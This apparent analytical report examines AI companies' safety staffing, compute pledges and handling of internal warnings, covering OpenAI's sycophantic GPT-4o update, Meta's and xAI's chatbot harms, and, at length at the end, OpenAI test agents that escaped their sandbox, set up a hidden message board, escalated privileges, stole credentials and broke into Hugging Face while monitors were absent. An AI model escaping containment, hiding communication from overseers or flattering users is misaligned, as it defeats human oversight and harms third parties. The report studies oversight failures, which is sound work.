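Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their plan as a move towards testing models already under development, with less emphasis on theories about how to control future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy that many safety researchers would choose, but OpenAI had announced a different one ten months earlier and had already used that earlier strategy to recruit and keep staff.

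### How much 20% was

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Journalists interpreted OpenAI's compute pledge differently. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it more narrowly as a fifth of what OpenAI had secured at the time. Leike wrote at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

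The words "to date" matter because they fix the amount at its July 2023 level while the company keeps growing. The table compares two readings of the pledge using invented numbers. It assumes that OpenAI had 10,000 identical chips in July 2023 and tripled its total every year. The team gets 2,000 chips for all four years under the more generous reading, but only 500, or 5% of the original total, under the other.

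| Time since the pledge | OpenAI's chips | Share if the team has 2,000 | Share if the team has 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 30,000 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 90,000 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Three years | 270,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Someone who took OpenAI's pledge to mean a fifth of its compute would expect 18,000 chips after two years, but OpenAI could keep the pledge with 2,000, or even 500.

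These numbers also make it harder to judge whether the reported share of 1% to 2% broke the pledge. Under the less generous reading, the team's share should have fallen from 5% to 1.7% over the first year, so 1% to 2% would have been too low for most of that year and about right by the end. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it may not have broken the pledge, since the four years don't end until July 2027.

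Waiting until the fourth year to provide the chips might have made sense, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards. But the team would still have needed to know when the chips would arrive, and to last until then. OpenAI gave it no schedule, according to Kahn's source, and disbanded it in the first year.

The figure is unrelated to the 20% monitoring overhead that comes up in the commitments of 2026.

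### Whether the pledge was for one team

In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman made the same argument on social media.

OpenAI's original wording partly supports this, since OpenAI could have given some of the compute to other teams without breaking its word. It promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected "many teams to contribute".

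In the subtitle of the same announcement, however, OpenAI wrote in a single sentence that it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of its compute "to this effort". Most readers would have assumed that the team would get most of that compute, and the company apparently didn't correct them for a year.

The reply to the senators also changed what the compute was for, which is a bigger problem. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. The reply's phrase "safety efforts happening across our company" would include that existing work. For example, OpenAI has to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests if it wants to sell the product. If that training counts towards the 20%, the company could keep its promise without running any extra experiments on superintelligence.

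OpenAI did not name the other teams or say how many chips they had received, so outsiders cannot verify or disprove the statement "we continue to uphold this commitment."

### The teams that came after

OpenAI later dissolved AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, it also dissolved Mission Alignment, which helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. According to a disputed Financial Times report of August 2026, the Preparedness team ceased to exist at the end of July.

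News reports disagree on how many safety teams have closed. The Next Web counts three, leaving out Mission Alignment. Adnkronos lists Mission Alignment among the earlier closures but still calls Preparedness the third safety team to disappear. Leaving Mission Alignment out of the count seems fair because it was at least partly a communications team.

OpenAI denied the report and told The Next Web that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

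The Next Web points out that OpenAI doesn't dispute the Financial Times report that senior staff in existing teams were taking over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two sides mostly disagree about whether several specialists in different places, with one boss, are still a team. Neither side said how many people did this work full time in June and how many did it in August, which would be more useful to anyone interested in resources.

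Several facts make the change look like a reduction. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, but after about five months he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left, as did Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, and Josh Achiam, the chief futurist. OpenAI called the reorganisation a "streamlining process", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The production pressure was obvious, since the stock listing was approaching and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

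But OpenAI was losing executives in many departments that year. Business Insider counted 12 departures, including people who ran revenue and operations. Nobody seems to have lost a job in the Preparedness reorganisation. OpenAI also responded quickly to Astra's test results in early August, after the team had supposedly gone, so somebody there could still run the tests and be heard.

### A separate team, or safety staff in every team

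Outsiders can easily track a separate team. Superalignment had named leaders, about 25 members and a promised amount of compute, so reporters could compare the promise with what the team received. Being separate also let the team work on problems that no product had yet. No company was close to launching a superintelligence in 2023, so product managers had no reason to fund research on controlling one.

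The drawback of a separate team is that other executives set its budget and other engineers have to act on its findings. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where people at some distance from the models they assess file warnings that are then forgotten.

Placing the staff within development teams fixes some of this. A security specialist who sits with the engineers may notice a strange log the morning it appears, and can get the problem fixed without asking another department for help or chips. Many security organisations have made this change and called it an improvement.

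However, the specialist now probably reports to a manager with a release date, who can easily move that person onto launch work. If the specialist were on a separate team, the manager would at least have to ask someone who could say no.

Specialist teams can also miss some dangers that span their fields, as in Rasmussen's account of teams that each rely on another's defence. Astra's hacking skill was more worrying because the model was also hard to monitor, so somebody has to consider both results together. In OpenAI's new arrangement, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this, but The Next Web's worry that no single team "holds the whole picture" is serious.

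The right place for safety staff probably depends on their job. Engineers who build a safeguard should work closely with the people developing the model. People who decide whether the safeguard is good enough shouldn't answer to the person who wants to launch, and research on future systems needs a budget that a product manager can't take. A company can combine these by placing specialists in product teams while a head of safety hires them, sets their pay and can refuse to lend them out.

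OpenAI's statement could describe such a combination, depending on whether Jain can reserve chips or keep her staff off a launch. A reporting line alone doesn't give her either power. Superalignment's leaders couldn't get the chips even though they included the company's chief scientist.

### Compute, money and people in 2026

Anthropic has published the clearest recent figure for compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how they divide their compute, and gave the company's own numbers. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during the week of July 13 to 20, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Within the part of that research driven by AI systems, safety work took about 12% of the compute.

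Safety work here includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people than on chips.

This 6% and the 1% to 2% that Superalignment reportedly received measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic is several times more generous. The OpenAI figure is one team's share of all the company's compute. Anthropic's covers all its safety research, as a share of a total that excludes chips that serve customers. If research and development used half of Anthropic's chips that week, safety research took about 3% of the company's total compute.

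A measurement from a single week can also mislead. If safety researchers use 60 chips out of 1,000, their share is 6%. If the company then starts a training run on another 1,000 chips, their share drops to 3%, although they still have 60. The share rises again when a training run ends, so a company could report a higher share by measuring in a quiet week. There's no sign that Anthropic did this, and it plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would make choosing a favourable week harder.

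Other figures from the same release suggest that human attention may be scarcer than compute. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be the right number if the automated review is good, but doubling the compute for safety wouldn't give people more time to read transcripts.

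It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and sort it into capabilities research and other work. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

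Investors have asked laboratories for financial figures, but Anthropic's draft prospectus, a document for potential investors in its share listing, did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Reuters reviewed the draft, in which about 80 of the 261 pages of main text covered risks. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading prospectuses, so this admission is more reliable than a similar statement in a blog post.

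The public version, which Anthropic filed on October 26, allows a rough guess at how much the company spent on compute for safety research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. If between a third and four-fifths of this went to research and development, and the July week was typical, compute for safety research would have cost between about $180 million and $430 million in six months, or between 1% and 3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. This excludes salaries. The range is wide because the share for research and development is a guess.

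A total of safety spending would also leave out the cost of delays. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which may have cost more than a year of safety salaries.

Estimates of safety staffing are even rougher. In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which she called a rough estimate. She also described investment in safety roles as close to a rounding error compared with the money for more powerful systems. A large airliner holds perhaps 300 people. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so even if all 300 worked there, they would make up less than 6% of its staff.

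The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends heavily on whom one counts. For example, a company of 1,000 people might have 40 with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, 60 who work on security, and another 100 who spend a fifth of their time testing models for dangerous abilities. Counting only titles gives 4%. Adding the security staff gives 10%, and adding the testers' hours gives 12%. If the company moved its safety staff into product teams and changed their titles, counting titles would make it look as if it had abandoned safety, even if everyone kept doing the same work. Counting titles could also miss a real cut if people kept their titles but managers gave them other work.

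Safety grades don't show how much companies spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies, a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies on public data and information the companies supplied, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The six categories include risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, but not spending, so a company could improve its grade by publishing a better policy while cutting the team responsible for carrying it out.

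Even with an accurate annual figure, an outsider could tell little about how a company responds to warnings. If safety research took 6% of Anthropic's compute both before and after a serious warning, executives might have ignored the warning, or they might have moved half of that compute to the new problem the next day. An outsider would need to know what staff asked for, when they asked, and what they got. Kahn's anonymous sources gave a rough account of this for one team over ten months.

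## Warnings about chatbots already in public use

Three disputes over chatbots provide more evidence of what staff asked for and what they got. They concern flattery by ChatGPT, romantic conversations between Meta's chatbots and children, and sexualised images made by xAI's Grok. The products already had millions of users, so if the staff's warnings were right, the public would probably find out fairly soon.

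The evidence is uneven. OpenAI has admitted its mistake. The Meta case relies on internal messages that New Mexico's lawyers obtained and chose to file, and the xAI case relies mostly on anonymous sources.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

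*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* described OpenAI's first explanation as "paper thin". The company's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more useful. Before a launch, expert testers talk to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Some said the new version felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

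Automated tests gave generally good results, as did an A/B test in which OpenAI let a small group of users try the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The company released the new version and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

It's easy to see why the ratings outweighed the testers' concerns. Suppose 10,000 people each rate one answer from the old version, another 10,000 each rate one from the new version, and approval rises from 60% to 63%. A gap that large would almost never appear by chance. Suppose also that three out of ten testers say something is wrong but can't explain what. In a launch meeting, their concern would sound like a matter of taste next to the measured rise in approval.

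But the 63% only measures whether people liked the answer when they read it, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its A/B tests included the same kind of rating, so they partly measured whether the model had learned to earn approval and couldn't show that approval was the wrong thing to reward. The testers' unease didn't depend on those ratings, which made it better evidence than it looked.

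The tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and none of them covered the problem. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it hadn't made their work part of the launch process. The company later described its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Launching was the default unless the testers could justify a delay.

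By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company hasn't said how many people worked on this or what it cost.

OpenAI changed its launch rule so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality can now formally block a launch. It committed to acting on testers' judgement or imperfect measurements even when A/B tests look good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

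Under this rule, the three uneasy testers in the example could stop a launch. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, or how strongly. An executive could still hear the same complaint and approve the update, though that decision would be harder to defend afterwards.

As an admission, this account is fairly credible, but the word "slightly" is OpenAI's, and a tester might have chosen a stronger one.

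### Meta's chatbots and minors

Safety staff at Meta objected that the company was building chatbots for companionship, including sexual and romantic interactions, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters report carried by DZRH. The objections appear in internal emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in January 2026 in a lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram.

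Nick Clegg, who was Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and provoke a backlash, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*.

One Meta employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The request was modest, and lost use by teenagers would probably have been a bigger drawback for Meta than the engineers' time.

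The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". The evidence for Mark Zuckerberg's role is second-hand, since he wrote none of the disclosed messages. According to an internal summary from February 2024, he wanted AI companions to be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, on the principle of "choice and non-censorship", but he also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teens. Messages from the following month suggest that he opposed parental controls. Employees who lose an argument may overstate the chief executive's role in it, but the summary and the later messages are at least consistent with each other.

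Meta rejects the allegation. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the state had selected documents that misrepresented how the company made its decisions. Storyboard18 reports that he also pointed to Zuckerberg's instructions in the same filings that younger users shouldn't have access to explicit conversations and that adults shouldn't be able to create romantic underage characters.

Both sides' accounts of what Zuckerberg said could be true, because he could have banned explicit conversations with younger teens and still refused the stricter limits his staff wanted. The dispute is over conversations that are romantic but not explicit. According to a later Reuters story on KSL NewsRadio's website, Reuters reported in 2025 on company documents showing that Meta's chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". That supports the staff's claim that the limits were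 loose, regardless of who set them.

The case went to trial in February 2026. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. This part of the trial was about whether Meta had properly informed young people of the risks on its platforms, so the verdict wasn't specifically about chatbots.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and add safeguards, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there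 from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor.

The judge was unimpressed by Meta's defence of the chatbots and concluded that the company should have expected misuse. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people didn't use the chatbots as instructed. The judge's factual finding on chatbots cites an expert on online child exploitation rather than the staff messages, so it supports the warning but doesn't establish who rejected it.

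Parts of the order will take staff time. For example, a person must review, within 48 hours, every report of child sexual exploitation involving New Mexico users. If 600 reports arrived each week and each took 20 minutes, Meta would need about five full-time reviewers. Meta must also file a progress report with the court twice a year.

The state had also asked for a monitor, paid by Meta, who could receive confidential reports from the company's employees, according to Fortune (2026). Such a monitor would let safety employees bypass executives who had turned down their requests. Meta objected to the state's demands as a whole, arguing that they infringed parental rights and singled out Meta when teenagers use hundreds of apps.

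Meta said it would appeal. The court-ordered measures last for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. They apply only in New Mexico, and Huamani and Schuettler report that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

In August Meta also settled with nearly every other state and territory, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press article *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The $25 billion in that title comes from a separate privacy case.

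Meta's revenue last year was more than $200 billion. The two New Mexico payments in the child safety case add up to less than two days' revenue, while the settlement is worth about a month's. A month's revenue is enough to change the decisions of a company that would otherwise bear only part of the damage it causes. But the settlement ended a trial about addictive social media, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as a penalty for ignoring warnings about chatbots.

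### xAI's safety staff and Grok's image tools

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, attribute the figure to two people. That team worked on major dangers such as cyberweapons, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as the number of people working on image abuse.

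A small group of senior leaders was also responsible for preventing widespread harm. Three of them announced in early December, just before the abuse began, that they were leaving. The Information reported that managers at X, the social network that includes Grok, had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Gold cites that report in her CNN article, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

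X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the Post's sources. The concern was well founded because X usually found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include newly generated images. The teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI, so even safety staff lacked a good way to report concerns.

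Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can scan images for children and make the model more cautious when one is detected. He added that this slows down replies, requires more computation and sometimes blocks harmless requests. The staff were therefore asking managers to provide more computing power and accept a slightly worse product, as well as to give the issue their attention.

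The reports suggest that Elon Musk wanted fewer restrictions. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". In a meeting a few weeks before the abuse became widespread, he was "really unhappy" about limits on Grok's image generator. Another source said staff had consistently raised concerns with him about inappropriate content. Devin Kim's lawsuit, which alleges that xAI fired him for complaining about safety, is consistent with this but is only one side's account.

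According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk also promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. It has much the same weakness as OpenAI's approval ratings, because a minute of sexual role play counts as much as a minute of help with homework.

In December xAI added its editing tools to X, where anyone with an account could use them. People soon began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found that 2% of the people in its sample appeared to be 18 or younger. The group used Google's Gemini model to judge their ages, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Both figures are rough,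 but they suggest more than a few isolated errors.

xAI and Musk didn't answer the Post's questions, and CNN received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. X said that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible.

Grok posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's output isn't a company admission. The closest thing to one came from an xAI employee, who told a user on January 1 that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails.

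*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Grok restricted its image tools to paying subscribers on January 9. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, had given X until the same day to explain how it was protecting users. X later said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal, but the Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team.

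Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, said in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards gradually under public and regulatory pressure. She had no inside view of xAI's systems, but the dates fit her account. Despite the new safeguards, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation.

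### What moved resources in each case

| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Expert testers | Safety staff and Nick Clegg | Safety staff at X and, reportedly, others who spoke to Musk |
| Evidence they had | A feeling that the model was off | Foreseeable sexual use by teenagers | Tools that could make illegal images, and filters that would miss them |
| Who decided | OpenAI; it names no one | Allegedly Zuckerberg and generative AI leaders | Reportedly Musk |
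| Known cost of the response | A withdrawn update and staff time | $942 million in New Mexico, if the rulings survive appeal | Limits on a popular feature and new hiring, with no figures |
| What changed | Launch rule and tests | Court-ordered limits on chatbots | Partial restrictions on images |
| Basis of the account | Company admission | Court documents, disputed by Meta | Mostly anonymous sources |

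In all three cases, the available evidence suggests that the warning alone wasn't enough to prompt action. Companies responded fastest when the harm was visible. OpenAI began its rollback three days after completing the release, and Grok's first restriction came about two weeks after the surge in images began. OpenAI's problem was also much easier to fix, because the company could return to an earlier model that people already liked.

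Public harm doesn't always make a company want to stop. Average daily downloads of Grok rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December. During the scandal, Musk wrote that heavy use was slowing Grok down and that xAI was adding computers to serve users. The threat from regulators probably influenced xAI more than embarrassment did.

Legal action was by far the slowest, with more than two years between the Meta messages and the judge's order. But it started to have an effect before the ruling, since the judge found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to protections for adolescents during the litigation. He also barred the company from weakening the minimum protections for five years unless the state or the court agrees, whereas OpenAI can change its launch rule at any time.

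The Meta employees' messages were also useful to the state's lawyers long after the employees had lost the argument. That may encourage staff elsewhere to put their warnings in writing, but it may also lead executives to discourage them from doing so.

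## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The disputes over chatbots were about products that millions of people already used, but in 2026 OpenAI staff were worried about internal tests, so outsiders couldn't see whether the staff were right. In July, AI agents in one of those tests got onto the internet, broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data.

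### The emails to executives

On September 29, 2026, Frenkel and colleagues reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives "months before" the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during the tests that measure their abilities and help secure them. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

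The reporters saw the messages, so the account is stronger than one that relies only on anonymous sources' memories. But they paraphrased the emails without dating them or listing the measures the employees wanted. The executives' reported answer was about the schedule and didn't dispute the risk. The executives could have argued that the sandbox made extra monitoring unnecessary, since OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. Perhaps somebody did, in a part of the exchange the reporters left out.

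The full article, which DT Next carried, describes a longer series of complaints. Two employees said workers had raised concerns about testing for months, including the lack of monitoring. Staff also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

It isn't clear who turned the two employees down. Staff told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. A president can probably change a release date, but a security chief may have to ask someone else to change it.

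OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to safety and took all security reports seriously. He said it had internal channels for safety issues and was changing its practices, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the printed reply, he didn't deny that the employees had sent the emails or that executives had answered as described. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its coverage with some care, but it could easily have printed a denial if he had given one.

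### Complaints about the rest of OpenAI's security

Outside researchers told the Times about similar treatment. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from an Anthropic model. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

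In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account unless Pusateri was counting from when the right engineers learned of them.

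Neither report could have warned executives about the agents, because Objective-See wrote after the break-in and both groups had found ways for outsiders to attack OpenAI or its users. Their experience is better evidence of how OpenAI handled reports of security flaws than of what it knew about its tests.

The same is true of the older complaints in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including to senior leaders and the board. They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology, partly because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in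 security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

Tighter access controls might have limited what the agents could reach inside OpenAI, where, according to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets. But controls designed to keep spies out wouldn't necessarily have alerted anyone that the agents had got onto the internet.

### What staff saw between May and early July

OpenAI's August 26 account is the best description of the earlier signals. In May and June, the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. One of them, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, later drove most of the attack. In many of the training environments, the agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

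On May 12 an agent left a note in an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents about a missing file. More agents began to leave messages there, and the service became their message board. On May 26 an agent used the same service to reach the internet. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent's use of the board. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention whom the team told.

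On June 26, agents gained administrator-level access to the package service. The monitoring tool raised its alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the message board, and on-call staff then let the test continue. OpenAI has not made clear whether those staff knew about the administrator access or the observation in May, either of which would have made the alert look much more serious.

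The agents' activity overloaded the package service and took it down on July 4, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board by accident, because the leaders responsible for the response didn't know that the board existed or what it meant. People elsewhere in the company had seen it in May and again eight days before the incident.

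OpenAI therefore did assign engineers to the problem in early July. They repaired the damaged service, which is a sensible response to an outage, but the agents that had damaged it were free to start again. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by July 8, and that day agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes while it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. These might have shown staff what was happening. Before the break-in, the company ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the attack. The employees' complaint was accurate at least about these tests.

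OpenAI had also switched off some of the protections it puts on its products to find out what the models could do without them. That is a reasonable way to run such a test, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can read a model's reasoning without restricting what the model does. Because the monitors already existed, the employees' request may have required mostly compute and some engineering time rather than years of new research.

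### From the break-in to the public admission

The table combines OpenAI's timeline with dates from Forlini's August article.

| Date in July | What the agents did | What the companies knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI had repaired the package service and restarted its tests |
| 10 | Found login credentials for Hugging Face and shared them | OpenAI didn't notice |
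| 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and extended their access | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 | Were working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 | Continued inside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data were affected |
| 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
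| 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 | | OpenAI admitted responsibility in public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

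Suspicious activity involving credentials for OpenAI's own package service triggered the alert on July 19. If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Once it knew, it acted quickly and disclosed the attack within two days of the alert. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

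### Whether more monitoring would have prevented the attack

Critics have blamed the break-in directly on the ignored emails. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) described a "greedy company" whose bad choice caused chaos, and predicted that the Times headline would be the main exhibit in any lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. Even if the attack was foreseeable, granting the employees' request might not have stopped it.

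The strongest evidence that better monitoring would have prevented the breach comes from OpenAI. The company says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When an alert did reach staff on July 19, they began stopping the tests the same day. If they had responded as quickly to a page on July 10, they would probably have prevented the breach.

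The monitors would also have given staff much clearer evidence than the June alert did. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." An engineer can dismiss odd network traffic as a harmless side effect of a hacking test, but would find it hard to let the test continue after reading that sentence.

However, OpenAI was describing its August system. During the investigation, its researchers used what they had learned from the attack to make their monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the spring version might have missed more. Monitors were also running on many training runs in May and June, when the message board first appeared, but OpenAI hasn't made clear whether they covered the runs in question. If they did, they either missed the board or flagged it and nobody stopped the run.

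The measures might also not have covered the model that drove the attack. The employees wrote about the newest models, and executives replied about a release date. The model that drove the attack was for internal research only, and its training may not have begun when the employees wrote. If OpenAI had agreed to monitor only models it was about to release, agents running the research model could have gone unwatched. The tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, but its agents played a smaller part. Requiring a monitor for every hacking test, regardless of the model, would have avoided this gap. Nobody has reported whether the employees wanted monitoring for every hacking test or only for models about to be released.

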